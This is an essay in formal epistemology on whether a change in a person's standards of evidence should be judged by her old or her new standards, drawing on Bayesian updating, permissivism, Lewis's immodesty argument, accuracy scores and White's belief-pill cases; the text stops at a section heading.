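# Should a change of epistemic standards be judged by the old standards or the new?

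## What it is to change one's standards of evidence

A person's *epistemic standards* are whatever takes her from a body of evidence to beliefs or degrees of confidence. In most changes of mind, she learns something new and responds to it by the standards she already had. Occasionally her standards change, and her beliefs change with them, even though she has learned nothing new about the matter in question. Philosophers disagree about how to judge such a change, since it may be a mistake by her old standards and an improvement by her new ones.

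Suppose that Ruth, a physicist, is comparing two theories that fit every measurement so far equally well. One is simpler, while the other ties the phenomenon they both explain to several more that physicists had treated separately. Ruth has always cared most about simplicity, so she is 90% confident in the simple theory and 10% confident in the unifying one. Over a couple of years, she comes to think that unification matters more. She sees no new measurements and nobody shows her an argument she had missed, yet she ends up 70% confident in the unifying theory. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* presents this case, without Ruth or the numbers, as a difficulty for the standard account of how to change one's mind.

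That account is Bayesian, meaning it represents degrees of confidence as probabilities. Ruth's *prior* in a theory is her confidence in it before she counts the evidence in question. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false. Her odds after the evidence are her prior odds multiplied by that ratio. Both theories make Ruth's measurements equally probable, so the ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 9 to 1 against the unifying theory. To reach 7 to 3 in its favour through evidence, she would need findings 21 times more probable on that theory than on its rival, but she has made that shift without any such findings.

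Under the standard rule, Conditionalization, when a person learns E, her new confidence in a claim H should equal her earlier confidence in H given E. That is her earlier confidence that H and E are both true, divided by her earlier confidence in E. If she learns nothing, her confidence should not change, so Ruth has broken the rule. Meacham accepts that most changes of this kind are irrational, but suggests that a change in what a person values in a theory may be an exception.

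### Ways of modelling standards

Philosophers have modelled standards in several ways, and the choice affects what counts as changing them. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, mentions three: rules of the form "given this evidence, believe that", beliefs about the correct way to form other beliefs, and, for Bayesians, a person's prior and conditional probabilities. Her own argument needs only what these have in common, a function from bodies of evidence to states of belief which the person takes to lead to the truth. (This is close to *immodesty*, the property of standards whose user will estimate them to be at least as accurate as any rival.)

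The rule model fits what many people mean by standards. An *evidential norm* is a rule about what counts as evidence and how much weight it gets, such as a rule that discounts arguments of a kind with no track record. In Bayesian terms, a change of norm can look quite different from Ruth's change, in which her priors moved and her likelihood ratio stayed at 1. Someone who gives up the discounting rule may keep her prior and change the ratio instead. If she starts at 10% and gives an argument no weight, she stays at 10%. If she comes to think the argument is six times more likely to turn up when its conclusion is true than when it is false, her odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, and her confidence rises to 40%.

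If a person's standards are her beliefs about how to form beliefs, she can endorse one standard and follow another. Meacham also considers two other readings, on which her standards are her dispositions to respond to evidence or her intentions about how to respond. If they are her dispositions, telling her to follow them is close to telling her to do what she would do anyway. The time at which her standards change can also depend on the reading. Ruth might announce in January that unification matters more but keep favouring simple theories out of habit until June, in which case her standards change later if they are her dispositions than if they are her beliefs.

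In the probability model, a person has a single function that assigns a level of confidence to each claim given any body of evidence she might meet. Meacham calls this function an "ur-prior". A person who follows hers always has the confidence it assigns given her total evidence at the time. The model is exact, though few people could write down their own function.

On another model, a person's standards depend on what she wants from her beliefs. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, explains that Thomas Kelly took from William James the thought that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate goals, and that different people may reasonably weigh them differently. Suppose a true belief has a value of 1, a false belief has a value of −*w*, and suspending judgement has a value of 0. For someone whose confidence in a claim is *p*, believing it has an expected value of *p* − *w*(1 − *p*), which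 is positive when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). The threshold is 50% when *w* is 1 and 80% when *w* is 4. Two people who are both 70% confident can therefore differ in whether they believe the claim or suspend judgement.

This cannot be all that happened to Ruth, because her confidence itself changed. Such weights also have a limit, which Jackson (2026) points out in *The Case for Epistemic Options*. Belief and disbelief both risk error, so different attitudes to risk may make it permissible either to believe a claim or to suspend judgement on it, but they will not make belief and disbelief both permissible on the same evidence.

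### Uniqueness and permissivism

Whether Ruth could have been rational both before and after the change depends in part on whether a body of evidence can allow more than one rational attitude to a claim. *Permissivism* is the view that some bodies of evidence do, and *uniqueness* is the view that none does. As Smith recounts, the current debate began with Roger White's defence of uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005).

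Permissivism is the weaker thesis, because a single permissive case is enough to make it true. A permissivist can agree that there is only one rational degree of confidence that a fair coin will land heads, but a defender of uniqueness has to say the same about every claim, including those on which the evidence is thin or tangled. Schoenfield finds this hard to believe. If uniqueness is true, there must be some exact number of observed black ravens that makes it rational to believe all ravens are black, and ordinary reasoning seems ill-suited to discovering that the number is, say, 28.

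Permissivists also appeal to examples, such as palaeontologists' disagreement about what killed the dinosaurs, in which no one seems to be unreasonable. One reply, which Schoenfield takes from Alvin Goldman, is that two people rarely share all their evidence, since each has a lifetime of other experience. She doubts that such differences can explain a dispute among specialists who have read the same papers. They certainly don't explain why Ruth disagrees with her earlier self, since she has all the evidence she had then and differs only in knowing that she has since changed her mind.

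Permissivists disagree about whether the same evidence can support different views only for different people or also for one person. On the first position, two people with the same evidence might each be rational in holding different views, although neither could rationally hold the other's. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, note that some critics take the earlier arguments for uniqueness to show only that a single reasoner has no more than one rational option given her evidence. Jackson thinks a single person can have several rational options at a single moment, and concedes that even many permissivists reject this. Callahan (2019), in *Epistemic Existentialism*, defends an intermediate position, on which what it is rational for one person to believe can vary over time as she takes on different epistemic commitments.

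The form of permissivism most relevant to Ruth is *standards permissivism*, the view that what it is rational for a person to believe depends on her evidence and on which reasonable standards she holds. Titelbaum and Kopec likewise hold that several methods of reasoning are perfectly rational and that they do not always lead to the same conclusions. If Ruth's old and new standards are both reasonable, 10% was the right confidence for her before the change and 70% is the right confidence now.

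It does not follow that Ruth was right to go from one to the other. Someone who changed her standards every morning, always choosing reasonable ones, would hold a permissible view every day and would still seem badly confused. This is an extreme case of *arbitrary switching*, moving from one permitted belief or set of standards to another without new evidence. So permissivism leaves Ruth's problem unsolved. If uniqueness is true, at most one of her two degrees of confidence can be rational, so she has corrected a mistake, made one, or exchanged one mistake for another.

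### New evidence, derived standards and ultimate standards

Much of what people call a change of standards is just applying existing standards to new evidence. If Ruth had received a measurement that favoured the unifying theory by 21 to 1, she would have become 70% confident in the theory without changing her standards, because her conditional probabilities already fixed what she would think given that measurement.

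Ruth might also have revised a *derived* standard, one she held because a deeper standard supported it. Suppose she preferred simple theories because she believed they had usually turned out to be true. She then reads a survey of past theories, finds that the simple ones did no better than the rest, and drops the preference. She is right to do so by her deeper standard, which is to trust methods with a good record. If someone had written out her full set of conditional probabilities beforehand, this revision would not change them, because they would already include how far to trust simplicity given such a survey.

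A few cases are harder to classify. Suppose a scientist divides all her confidence between two theories, 40% and 60%, and then thinks of a third. Conditionalization would keep her confidence in the third theory at zero forever. Lin (2025) describes a remedy from Bruno de Finetti and L. J. Savage in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* She should reassign her confidence as if she had included the third theory from the beginning and had updated by conditionalization ever since. On that reading, she is still applying her old standards, but to a longer list of theories. Meacham notes that one can also count this as a change in the standards themselves.

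An *ultimate* standard rests on no deeper one. If Ruth had no further reason for preferring simplicity, and has none for now preferring unification, she has replaced one ultimate standard with another. Schoenfield argues that nobody, permissivist or not, can justify her most basic ways of weighing evidence without relying on them.

When Ruth responds to a measurement or a survey, some standard that she holds throughout determines whether she responded well, but when she replaces an ultimate standard, there is no deeper one to determine this. She may well keep other standards, such as consistency and fit with the measurements, but both theories meet those. Critics of the usual Bayesian picture have long complained about this gap. Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, names Bas van Fraassen as the most prominent critic who thinks the picture is too narrow to account for conversion.

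It is often unclear whether a standard is derived or ultimate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* cites the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine as one of the apparently irreconcilable disagreements that philosophers discuss. Bellarmine gave Scripture authority over questions about the heavens. His reliance on Scripture looks like an ultimate standard if it rested on nothing else. If he trusted Scripture because he thought he had good grounds to believe its author was reliable, the standard was derived, and the two men had more to argue about than it seems. Most people have probably never had occasion to find out which of their own standards are ultimate.

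### The decision, the transition and the beliefs afterwards

"Was it rational?" can also be asked about different things. An example from White's 2005 paper helps to distinguish them. A student wants to know whether some claim is true. She already has all the relevant evidence but cannot tell whether it supports the claim. If she goes to MIT, she will absorb standards by which the evidence supports the claim, and if she goes to Berkeley, standards by which it supports the opposite.

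Her *decision* to enrol at MIT looks pointless if her only aim is to answer the question, because she knows what she will end up believing and would end up believing it whether or not it was true. If she is going for the sake of a career, the decision may be sensible. Either way, the considerations that bear on it are ones she has before she goes.

The *transition* is the process by which her standards change once she is there. Her teachers might persuade her by argument, or she might pick up their habits because she admires them and wants to fit in. Rules that tie beliefs to present standards don't address how those standards change. Ruth satisfied a rule of this kind at 10% and satisfies it again at 70%. Meacham raises this gap as a worry about such rules and sees two possible replies. Either no norms govern how standards should change, or such norms exist and the theory is incomplete without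 them.

Conditionalization applies to the whole sequence, and Ruth's sequence violates it. Lin argues that this may be less decisive than it appears. He distinguishes norms about how things ought ideally to be from norms about what to do when they are not ideal. He reads Conditionalization as a norm of the first kind, which says that a person's earlier confidence, later confidence and evidence ought to fit together in a certain way. Someone whose priors were defective from the start can either keep them and go on violating whatever norm they violate, or correct them and violate Conditionalization. Insisting that she keep them assumes that Conditionalization takes priority, which needs a separate argument.

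As for the *beliefs the graduate holds afterwards*, a standards permissivist can say they are rational if the standards taught at MIT are reasonable, however she came by those standards. Schoenfield defends a similar view of a person who learns that she finds the arguments for God's existence convincing only because she grew up in a religious community, provided the evidence permits both belief and disbelief. White disagrees, and thinks the student should judge herself no better placed after graduating than before.

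A decision to change one's standards can be irrational even when the resulting beliefs are rational, and the reverse is also possible. For the student who enrols only to find the answer, the decision may be foolish and the later belief rational. Conversely, a large enough bribe could make it sensible to swallow a pill, like those in another of White's examples, that left a person with absurd standards and irrational beliefs. In Ruth's case there may be no decision to assess, because she never chose to start caring about unification. People disagree about changes like hers partly because they are answering different questions. There is an obvious case for judging the decision by the old standards, but the case for using the new ones is stronger when judging the beliefs that follow.

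There are five main answers to the question of which standards should decide. The first is that the old standards decide, because they are the only ones a person has when she makes the switch. The second is that the new standards decide, so a switch is rational if it receives *ratification*, meaning approval after the fact under the standards it led to. The third is that some standards are correct whoever holds them, and these determine whether a switch is rational, whatever the person thought before or after. The fourth is to look for tests that are acceptable under both sets of standards, such as consistency or success in prediction, and ask whether the new standards do better on them. The fifth is that replacing an ultimate standard is a choice that cannot be shown to be rational or irrational by any standard.

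## Why each set of standards ranks itself first

To settle the matter by asking which set of standards is more likely to lead her to the truth, Ruth would need to use some standards, and she might get different answers from her old ones and her new ones. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971).

### Lewis's argument

Lewis used "inductive method" to mean a systematic way of letting evidence govern degrees of belief, which is roughly the same thing as a person's standards in the probability model. Anyone choosing a method would like the most accurate one, but to be sure of picking it she would already have to know the truth about whatever she wanted to estimate, and then she would not need a method. The best she can do is choose the method with the highest estimated accuracy, much as she might bet on the horse with the highest estimated speed.

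She also needs a method to make that estimate, and her choice will depend on which method she uses. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines publishing rankings of consumer magazines. Readers would need to know which magazine to trust before they could use the rankings to choose one.

In Lewis's terms, one method *recommends* another if, by the first method's estimates, no rival is more accurate than the second. A method is immodest if it recommends itself. Whether it does can depend on which rivals one considers, how one measures accuracy and what evidence one has so far.

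Lewis then argued that a person can go on trusting a method only if it is immodest. Suppose she trusts method A, and by A's estimates method B is more accurate. Trusting A means accepting those estimates, so she should switch to B. If B's estimates favour a third method, she should switch again, and she can stop only when she reaches a method that recommends itself. Horowitz (2018), in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, adds details to the magazine example to show what goes wrong otherwise. *Consumer Reports* recommends one toaster but also names *Consumer Bulletin* as the best magazine, and *Consumer Bulletin* recommends a different toaster. A reader who tries to follow *Consumer Reports* in everything can't tell which toaster to buy.

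An immodest method doesn't necessarily deserve trust. Lewis borrowed an example from Stephen Barker about a crystal gazer who wants to know whether crystal gazing is reliable. She looks into her crystal ball and sees "Yes". Her method is immodest but worthless. So immodesty isn't sufficient for a good method, though it is necessary. Someone who had just taken up crystal gazing could approve of her own switch in the same way.

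### Carnap's methods and Spielman's objection

Lewis hoped that requiring immodesty might at least rule out some methods. He tested this on a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which differ only in a number called lambda (λ). A person using one of them adds an imaginary sample of λ things, divided equally among the possible kinds, to the sample she has observed. She then uses the proportions in the combined sample as her estimates.

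Suppose a naturalist has seen ten birds from a very large population, seven green and three brown, and knows there are no other colours. With λ = 0, her confidence that the next bird will be green is 7/10, or 70%. With λ = 2, she adds one imaginary bird of each colour and gets 8/12, or 67%. With λ = 14, she adds seven of each and gets 14/24, or 58%. The higher λ is, the more slowly she learns from what she sees.

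For accuracy, Lewis used a measure of Carnap's. Take all the samples of some size *t* that someone could draw from the population, estimate the share of each kind from each sample, and average the squared errors. If there are *k* kinds and *S* is the sum of the squares of their true shares, the average error is approximately

[*t*(1 − *S*) + λ²(*S* − 1/*k*)] / [*k*(*t* + λ)²].

The first term in the numerator comes from chance in sampling. The second comes from the imaginary sample, which pulls the estimate towards equal shares and so adds error when the true shares are unequal. The error is smallest when λ = (1 − *S*)/(*S* − 1/*k*), whatever the value of *t*. If 80% of the birds are green, *S* is 0.68 and the best λ is about 1.8. If the colours are almost equally common, the best λ is very large, because the imaginary sample is then nearly right.

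The naturalist doesn't know *S*, so she has to estimate it by her own method. If she uses λ = 2, her estimate after ten birds is 0.59, which makes the best λ about 4.6. Her method therefore recommends a more cautious one. If she uses λ = 14, her estimate is 0.533, which makes 14 the best λ, so that method recommends itself. Lewis proved that exactly one lambda-method is immodest on any evidence that consists of a complete description of a sample.

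When everything in the sample is of one kind, or there is no sample yet, the only immodest lambda-method is the one with λ = 0. Someone who used it after seeing a single green bird would be certain that the next bird was green. Before seeing any birds, she would be certain that any two of them were the same colour. Lewis thought both conclusions plainly unreasonable. He kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy or the narrow choice of methods.

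Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that the equations contain a conceptual error. The naturalist has already seen seven green birds and three brown ones, but Lewis's measure includes errors she would have made on samples she knows she did not get. Spielman proposed that an estimate of accuracy should disregard circumstances that the evidence rules out. He proved that every admissible lambda-method is immodest under this rule, and concluded that Lewis's test was of no value for choosing among them.

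Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971. He thought it might be right on other grounds but would still leave λ = 0 as the only immodest method for someone with no observations. In his 1974 reply to Spielman, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Lewis reported that under Spielman's version of the change any lambda-method is immodest on any evidence, and he again presented immodesty as a condition of stable trust. These two points are compatible because, as Lewis had said in 1971, if all methods turned out to be immodest, requiring immodesty would not help anyone choose, but a method that lacked it would still be unfit to trust.

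Spielman's result is more troubling than Lewis's for someone wondering whether to change her standards. If Lewis's original theorem had been correct, a naturalist with λ = 2 could have discovered by her own method that she ought to be more cautious. With Spielman's correction, a naturalist who uses λ = 2 and a colleague who uses λ = 14 will each estimate that their own method is the best available.

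### The calculation for degrees of confidence

The same thing happens with a single claim. Philosophers usually call a degree of confidence a *credence* and write it as a number from 0 to 1. The Brier score, a common measure of a credence's accuracy, counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The error is the square of the difference between that number and the credence. A credence of 0.6 has an error of 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false.

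Now take someone whose credence is *p*, and ask what error she should expect from holding some credence *q*. She thinks the claim is true with probability *p*, so the expected error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Only the second term on the right depends on *q*. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so by her own standards no credence is better than the one she has.

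Suppose a person has a credence of 0.1 under her old standards and 0.6 under her new ones. The expected errors are:

| | Error expected from 0.1 | Error expected from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from 0.1 (old standards) | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Judged from 0.6 (new standards) | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Suppose someone's credence is 0.1 under the old standards and would be 0.6 under the new ones. Before switching, she expects the switch to raise her error from 0.09 to 0.34. Afterwards, she expects that going back would raise it from 0.24 to 0.49. The expected increase is 0.25 in both directions, though evidence that both sets of standards take into account can reduce it by bringing the two credences closer together. The 0.09 is lower than the 0.24 only because someone at 0.1 is more certain of the answer than someone at 0.6. She may be certain of the wrong answer, so the lower figure doesn't show that the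 old credence is better.

The equal penalties are a feature of the Brier score. Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021) also discusses an "enhanced log score", on which a credence of *x* in a claim scores log *x* − *x* if the claim is true and −*x* if it is false. With natural logarithms, the person at 0.1 expects to lose 0.32 by moving to 0.6, and the person at 0.6 expects to lose 0.58 by moving to 0.1. The losses differ, but each person still expects to do best by keeping their current credence. Measures with this property are called *strictly proper*. Anyone who uses such a measure and whose credences obey the laws of probability will expect her own credences to be more accurate than any other particular credences she might adopt.

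Someone with a credence of 0.1 can't consistently keep it while thinking that a particular alternative, such as 0.6, is more accurate. She can still think that a friend who has already looked up the answer has a more accurate credence than hers, whatever it is.

The result extends from single credences to whole sets of standards. Horowitz cites work by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, who showed that a person who wants to maximise expected accuracy should plan to update by conditionalization. This is because, for each thing she might learn, she expects her present conditional credence to be the most accurate one to adopt if she learns it. So if two people have different priors, each will expect a policy of updating from her own priors to be more accurate than a policy of updating from the other's. Schoenfield relies on this kind of self-endorsement to argue that a person has reason to stick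 with her present standards.

### Outright belief

People also simply believe things, disbelieve them or suspend judgement. A person can rank her own standards for these attitudes above a rival's because of what she values, even when the two agree on every probability.

In the earlier example, where a true belief scored 1 and a false one scored −*w*, the threshold for belief was *w*/(1 + *w*). More generally, if a true belief scores *R* and a false one scores −*W*, believing a claim with probability *p* has an expected value of *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*, and the threshold is *W*/(*R* + *W*). The threshold depends only on the ratio of *W* to *R*. If *W* is smaller than *R*, the formula gives a threshold below one half, but for probabilities below one half, disbelief has a higher expected value than belief. Pettigrew therefore puts the threshold at one half for anyone who cares at least as much about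 being right as about not being wrong.

Suppose two people both set *R* at 1, but the first sets *W* at 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8, and the second sets *W* at 9, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If both think a claim is 85% likely, the first believes it and the second suspends judgement. Believing has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 by the first person's weights, so by those weights suspending judgement would waste an opportunity. It has an expected value of 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5 by the second person's weights, which make believing rash.

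This kind of disagreement can persist even when everyone agrees on the evidence. In Pettigrew's example, someone is about to draw a ball at random from an urn that she knows contains seven purple balls and three green ones. The probability of purple is 0.7. People with thresholds below 0.7 will believe that the ball will be purple, and people with higher thresholds won't.

### Where differences in credence come from

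Kelly suggested that different weights on truth and error might also reasonably lead two people with the same evidence about an election to different credences. In Horowitz's version of the case, the person who cares more about truth is 70% confident that the Democrat will win, and the one who cares more about avoiding error is 60% confident. If Kelly is right, they can be as relaxed about their disagreement as two people in a diner who order different dishes because one likes salty food and the other likes sweet food.

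Horowitz argues that the comparison fails. Suppose that how each voter weighs truth against error determines how she scores accuracy, and that both scores are strictly proper. When the polls come in, the first voter should conditionalize on her priors, judged by her own score. She should do the same judged by the second voter's score, so she would still end up at 0.7. Her values therefore make no difference to her credence. Since the two voters have the same evidence, the difference in their credences must come from their priors. Perhaps the first thinks that leads in the polls tend to last, while the second thinks a lot can change in six months.

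One objection is that strictly proper scores differ in how they rank credences other than a person's own. Horowitz takes an example from Sarah Moss in which an evil scientist will change someone's credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets her choose which. On the Brier score the two are equally bad, since each adds 0.01 to the expected error. On the enhanced log score, 0.8 is slightly better. Values might therefore settle which she should choose, but only because the scientist has taken away the credence she thinks best. Horowitz doubts that we can learn much from this about ordinary disagreements, in which nobody has removed the best option.

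Someone could also keep Kelly's explanation by changing the rule for updating. The two voters might agree that the evidence supports 0.65, and then the bold one raises her credence to 0.7 while the cautious one lowers hers to 0.6. Horowitz objects that this goes beyond the evidence. Kelly's idea was that values affect what the evidence supports, but in this proposal the voters use their values only to adjust their credences afterwards.

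A third possibility is that priors are themselves a kind of value. Horowitz grants that this has some appeal for a preference like Ruth's, since one can speak loosely of valuing simplicity, but she finds it strained for priors in general. People who expect the future to resemble the past do so because they think it will, and her hunch is that differences in priors are best understood as disagreements about what is true. If she is right, Ruth can't treat the difference between her old and new views of the two theories as a matter of taste. Now that her credence is 70%, she has to regard her earlier 10% as less accurate, even if she also thinks it was reasonable at the time.

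Pettigrew accepts Horowitz's argument about scores but still thinks attitudes to risk can explain differences in credence, by affecting which priors a person chooses. When she chooses them, she has no probabilities with which to calculate an expected error, so she needs a rule that doesn't use any. One such rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a fraction *h* of the weight to the best case and the rest to the worst case. A higher *h* represents a greater willingness to take risks.

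Suppose exactly one of three theories is true. A person who gives each a credence of 1/3 will have a total Brier error of 0.67 whichever is true. If she instead gives one theory 3/4 and the others 1/8 each, her error will be 0.09 if her favourite is true and 1.34 if it isn't. The weighted error of these lopsided credences is 0.41 when *h* = 3/4 and 1.03 when *h* = 1/4, so they are better than the even ones in the first case and worse in the second. Pettigrew shows that the lopsided credences are the best possible choice when *h* = 3/4, and the even ones when *h* = 1/4.

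Hurwicz's rule depends only on the best and worst cases, so Pettigrew replaces it with one that gives a separate weight to each outcome, ranked from best to worst. A person with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for instance, should adopt those numbers as her credences in the three theories, in any order. If every set of weights were rational, every set of priors that obeys the laws of probability would be permissible for someone.

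None of this removes the tendency of standards to favour themselves. The rule with *h* = 3/4 lets a person choose any of the three theories as her favourite. Once she has chosen, Pettigrew has her calculate expected accuracy from her new priors in the ordinary way. She then expects a total error of 0.41 from her own credences and 1.19 from the equally permissible ones that favour another theory. Before choosing, she had no reason to prefer either set of credences, but now she has what looks to her like a strong reason to prefer her own.

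Schwarz argues in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality* that Pettigrew's proposal gets learning wrong. Someone on a remote island who has seen 17 birds, all green, should expect the next to be green. But on Pettigrew's view, people who are averse to risk must start by treating every possible sequence of colours as equally likely, so they learn nothing about the eighteenth bird from the first 17. People who like risk may do better, but they may also adopt priors on which 17 green birds make it likely that the next will be blue. This objection is serious because it suggests that attitudes to risk alone can't separate reasonable priors from absurd ones.

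Babic (2025), in a review of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, would use risk to describe credences, but not to tell people which to choose, because he doubts that people can choose what to believe. He measures a credence's risk by the gap between its best and worst possible scores. On the Brier score, a credence of 0.1 has an error of either 0.01 or 0.81, and a credence of 0.6 has an error of either 0.16 or 0.36. A person who moves from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore takes less risk, even though she expects the move to make her less accurate. She can consistently accept both descriptions, and the lower risk gives her no reason to think that 0.6 is closer to the truth.

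### When self-endorsement fails

The calculations above assume a strictly proper score. A simpler measure takes the error to be the distance between a person's credence and the truth, without squaring it. On this measure, someone with a credence of 0.1 expects an error of 0.18 from her own credence and only 0.10 from a credence of zero. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects 0.48 from her own and 0.40 from complete certainty. Neither set of standards now ranks itself first, but both recommend something worse, which is certainty without enough evidence. A person who knew that a coin had a 60% chance of landing heads would do best on this measure by being certain of heads. Horowitz adds, following Frank Arntzenius, that on this measure she should guess and stick to her guess even if she knows that more evidence will arrive within the hour.

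Graham Oddie and James Joyce use cases like the coin to argue against measures that aren't strictly proper. Pettigrew also rejects such measures, but mainly for other reasons. Schwarz suggests that the usual arguments may not apply when a person is choosing her priors. Someone who is very averse to error might have a credence of only 0.01 in some sceptical scenario, such as being deceived by all her senses, and feel uneasy about being so confident that it is false. By her own standards, she might do better by moving to a more cautious credence.

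Self-endorsement also fails when a person's credences violate the laws of probability. Suppose she is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. Whether or not it rains, her total Brier error will be 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and lowering both credences to 50% would reduce it to 0.50. She can see that this would be an improvement without knowing whether it will rain or appealing to anyone else's priors. Pettigrew describes a general theorem that holds for every strictly proper measure of the kind he uses. For any such credences, there are others that obey the laws and are more accurate in every possible case. No credences that obey the laws are open to this criticism, so Ruth can't use it against either of her two views.

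In other cases, a person doesn't endorse her own standards. In *Arbitrary switching and concern for truth*, Dandelet (2023) imagines Elizabeth, who is more drawn to true beliefs and less worried about false ones than most people. Her beliefs reflect these inclinations, but she considers them rash. A peddler offers her a pill that would make her as cautious as she thinks she should be and would remove a belief she has formed too quickly. It would make little sense for her to refuse on the grounds that her present inclinations favour keeping the belief. Dandelet concludes that if standards always seem best to the person who has them, they must be something she values, not merely an inclination.

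Whether Ruth's switch was a mistake by her old standards can therefore depend on what those standards were. If they included a considered view that simple theories are more likely to be true, she had reason at the time to expect the switch to make her less accurate. If she merely had a habit of favouring simple theories, and already suspected it was a prejudice, she could have welcomed the change before it happened.

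## The case for judging by the old standards

A person deciding whether to change her epistemic standards can use only the standards she already has. Philosophers have developed this idea mostly in reply to Roger White's argument against permissivism, in which he imagines someone choosing her beliefs by taking a pill.

### White's pills

Suppose Nadia is on a jury. She has heard all the testimony but hasn't yet weighed it, and she knows that it would be rational to conclude from it that the defendant is guilty and equally rational to conclude that he is innocent. Someone offers her two pills, one that would make her believe he is guilty and one that would make her believe he is innocent. Instead of weighing the testimony, she can pick a pill at random and swallow it.

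If both beliefs are rational on the evidence, Nadia will end up with a permitted belief whichever pill she takes, so it is hard to see what is wrong with choosing one at random. Yet weighing the testimony seems a much better way to find out what happened. White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs. On his view, at most one of the pills would give Nadia a rational belief, so a random choice would give her an irrational one at least half the time.

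Dandelet sets out what a permissivist could say instead. She could say that people refuse the pill because they wrongly assume uniqueness, but then she has to say that nearly everyone is mistaken. She could say that people never know when their evidence permits more than one belief, but then permissivism becomes much less interesting. Or she could find a truth-related reason to refuse the pill that applies even when Nadia knows both beliefs are permissible.

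Schoenfield looks for such a reason by considering two ways the pills might work. Suppose first that they change Nadia's belief but not her standards. She might then believe the defendant innocent while still weighing testimony in a way that points to his guilt. According to standards permissivism, that belief would not be rational for her. Nadia also has a simpler reason to refuse, because she trusts her own way of weighing testimony. If she expects it to give the right answer in four trials out of five, then by her own estimate using it gives her an 80% chance of a true belief, while taking a random pill gives her a 50% chance, because exactly one of the two beliefs is true.

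Suppose the pills work by changing her standards, and her belief changes as a result. Afterwards she could review the testimony and find that it supported her belief, which would be rational by her new standards. But before she takes a pill, she still thinks her current standards have an 80% chance of leading her to the truth and the new ones only 50%, so she should refuse this pill too.

White argues that because two beliefs are equally rational, two ways of acquiring them are equally good. Schoenfield accepts that the beliefs are equally rational but denies that the conclusion follows. The two methods might look equally good from some neutral standpoint, but not to Nadia, who has to choose between them.

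### The general argument

The same reasoning applies to any deliberate change of standards:

1. When a person decides whether to change her standards, she has to use the standards she has at the time.
2. By those standards, the new ones are less accurate than her own.
3. Someone who cares about the truth on some question should not choose to become, by her own estimate, less accurate about it.
4. So she should decline the change.

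People can predict what they will think later, but this doesn't refute the first premise. Nadia has to use her present standards to decide how much such a prediction matters. She knows that she would approve of any standards-changing pill after taking it, so she can't use her later approval to judge whether she has picked the right one.

The second premise is Lewis's point about immodesty, so the argument gives no one a reason to keep standards she doesn't endorse, such as Elizabeth's rash inclinations. The premise also compares two sets of standards applied to the same evidence, so a person might still expect to gain overall if changing her standards would also bring her new evidence.

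The third premise covers only people who want the truth about the question at hand. It doesn't rule out taking the pill for a large enough bribe. Nadia might also accept a slightly worse view of one trial in return for better views on many other subjects, and the argument doesn't address that exchange.

Dandelet has a deeper doubt about the third premise, which treats concern for truth as a preference for certain outcomes. She compares this concern instead to love, using an example from Bernard Williams. A man who can save either his wife or a stranger stops to check that morality permits him to favour his wife, and so has "one thought too many". A loving husband wouldn't consider the question, and would be content to be someone who didn't. Similarly, an agnostic might accept Pascal's argument that believing in God is prudent and still be unmoved by it. On Dandelet's account, caring about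 truth partly means being insensitive to such considerations when forming beliefs, and approving of that insensitivity.

This explains why someone would refuse a bribe to change her mind, and it does so without assuming that she ranks her own standards first. It doesn't explain why she would refuse a pill that offered no benefit, but Dandelet thinks that needs no special explanation, because people generally stay as they are when they have no reason to change. Dandelet's account is less helpful when someone recommends a change of standards as a way to discover the truth. The agnostic can't dismiss that recommendation as irrelevant to what she cares about, so she needs a way to judge whether it is right.

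### Deferring to a later self

A well-known argument for giving weight to one's future opinions is that someone who knows what she will rationally believe once she has more information seems to have no good reason to wait. She should treat her later self as an expert and adopt that belief now, a principle philosophers call Reflection. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, supports a general version of it with the example of a weather forecaster. At 6 p.m. the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, but his own rules for using overnight data guarantee that he will announce a chance below 20% at 8 a.m., whatever the data show. His procedures are clearly flawed. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have.

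Someone who is 10% confident of a claim but certain that a pill will make her 60% confident violates this principle. If she ought to respect her later opinion, she should become 60% confident now and doesn't need the pill.

Critics of van Fraassen's principle mostly replied with cases in which a person foresees that she won't be thinking properly. Spohn (2023) accepts that a later self who has learned something is an expert, but points out that a later self may be tired, forgetful, brainwashed or drugged. These exceptions don't cover Schoenfield's cases, in which the later self is well informed and perfectly rational. She adds the condition that the later self must have the same standards as the present one.

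She argues that people already apply this condition to other experts. An atheist who considers theism and atheism equally rational may agree that her local priest knows far more about the Bible than she does. She still won't defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles, because he weighs the evidence differently. She may think she is more likely to be right using her own standards, even with less information.

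Schoenfield applies the condition to a student much like the one choosing between MIT and Berkeley. This student is agnostic about a disputed philosophical distinction, which she would rationally come to accept at Oxford and reject at Harvard. She then learns that Oxford has admitted her and Harvard has not. The unrestricted principle implies that she should immediately start believing in the distinction, which is absurd. She can remain agnostic under Schoenfield's version because she will have different standards after Oxford.

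### Paul on mental corruption

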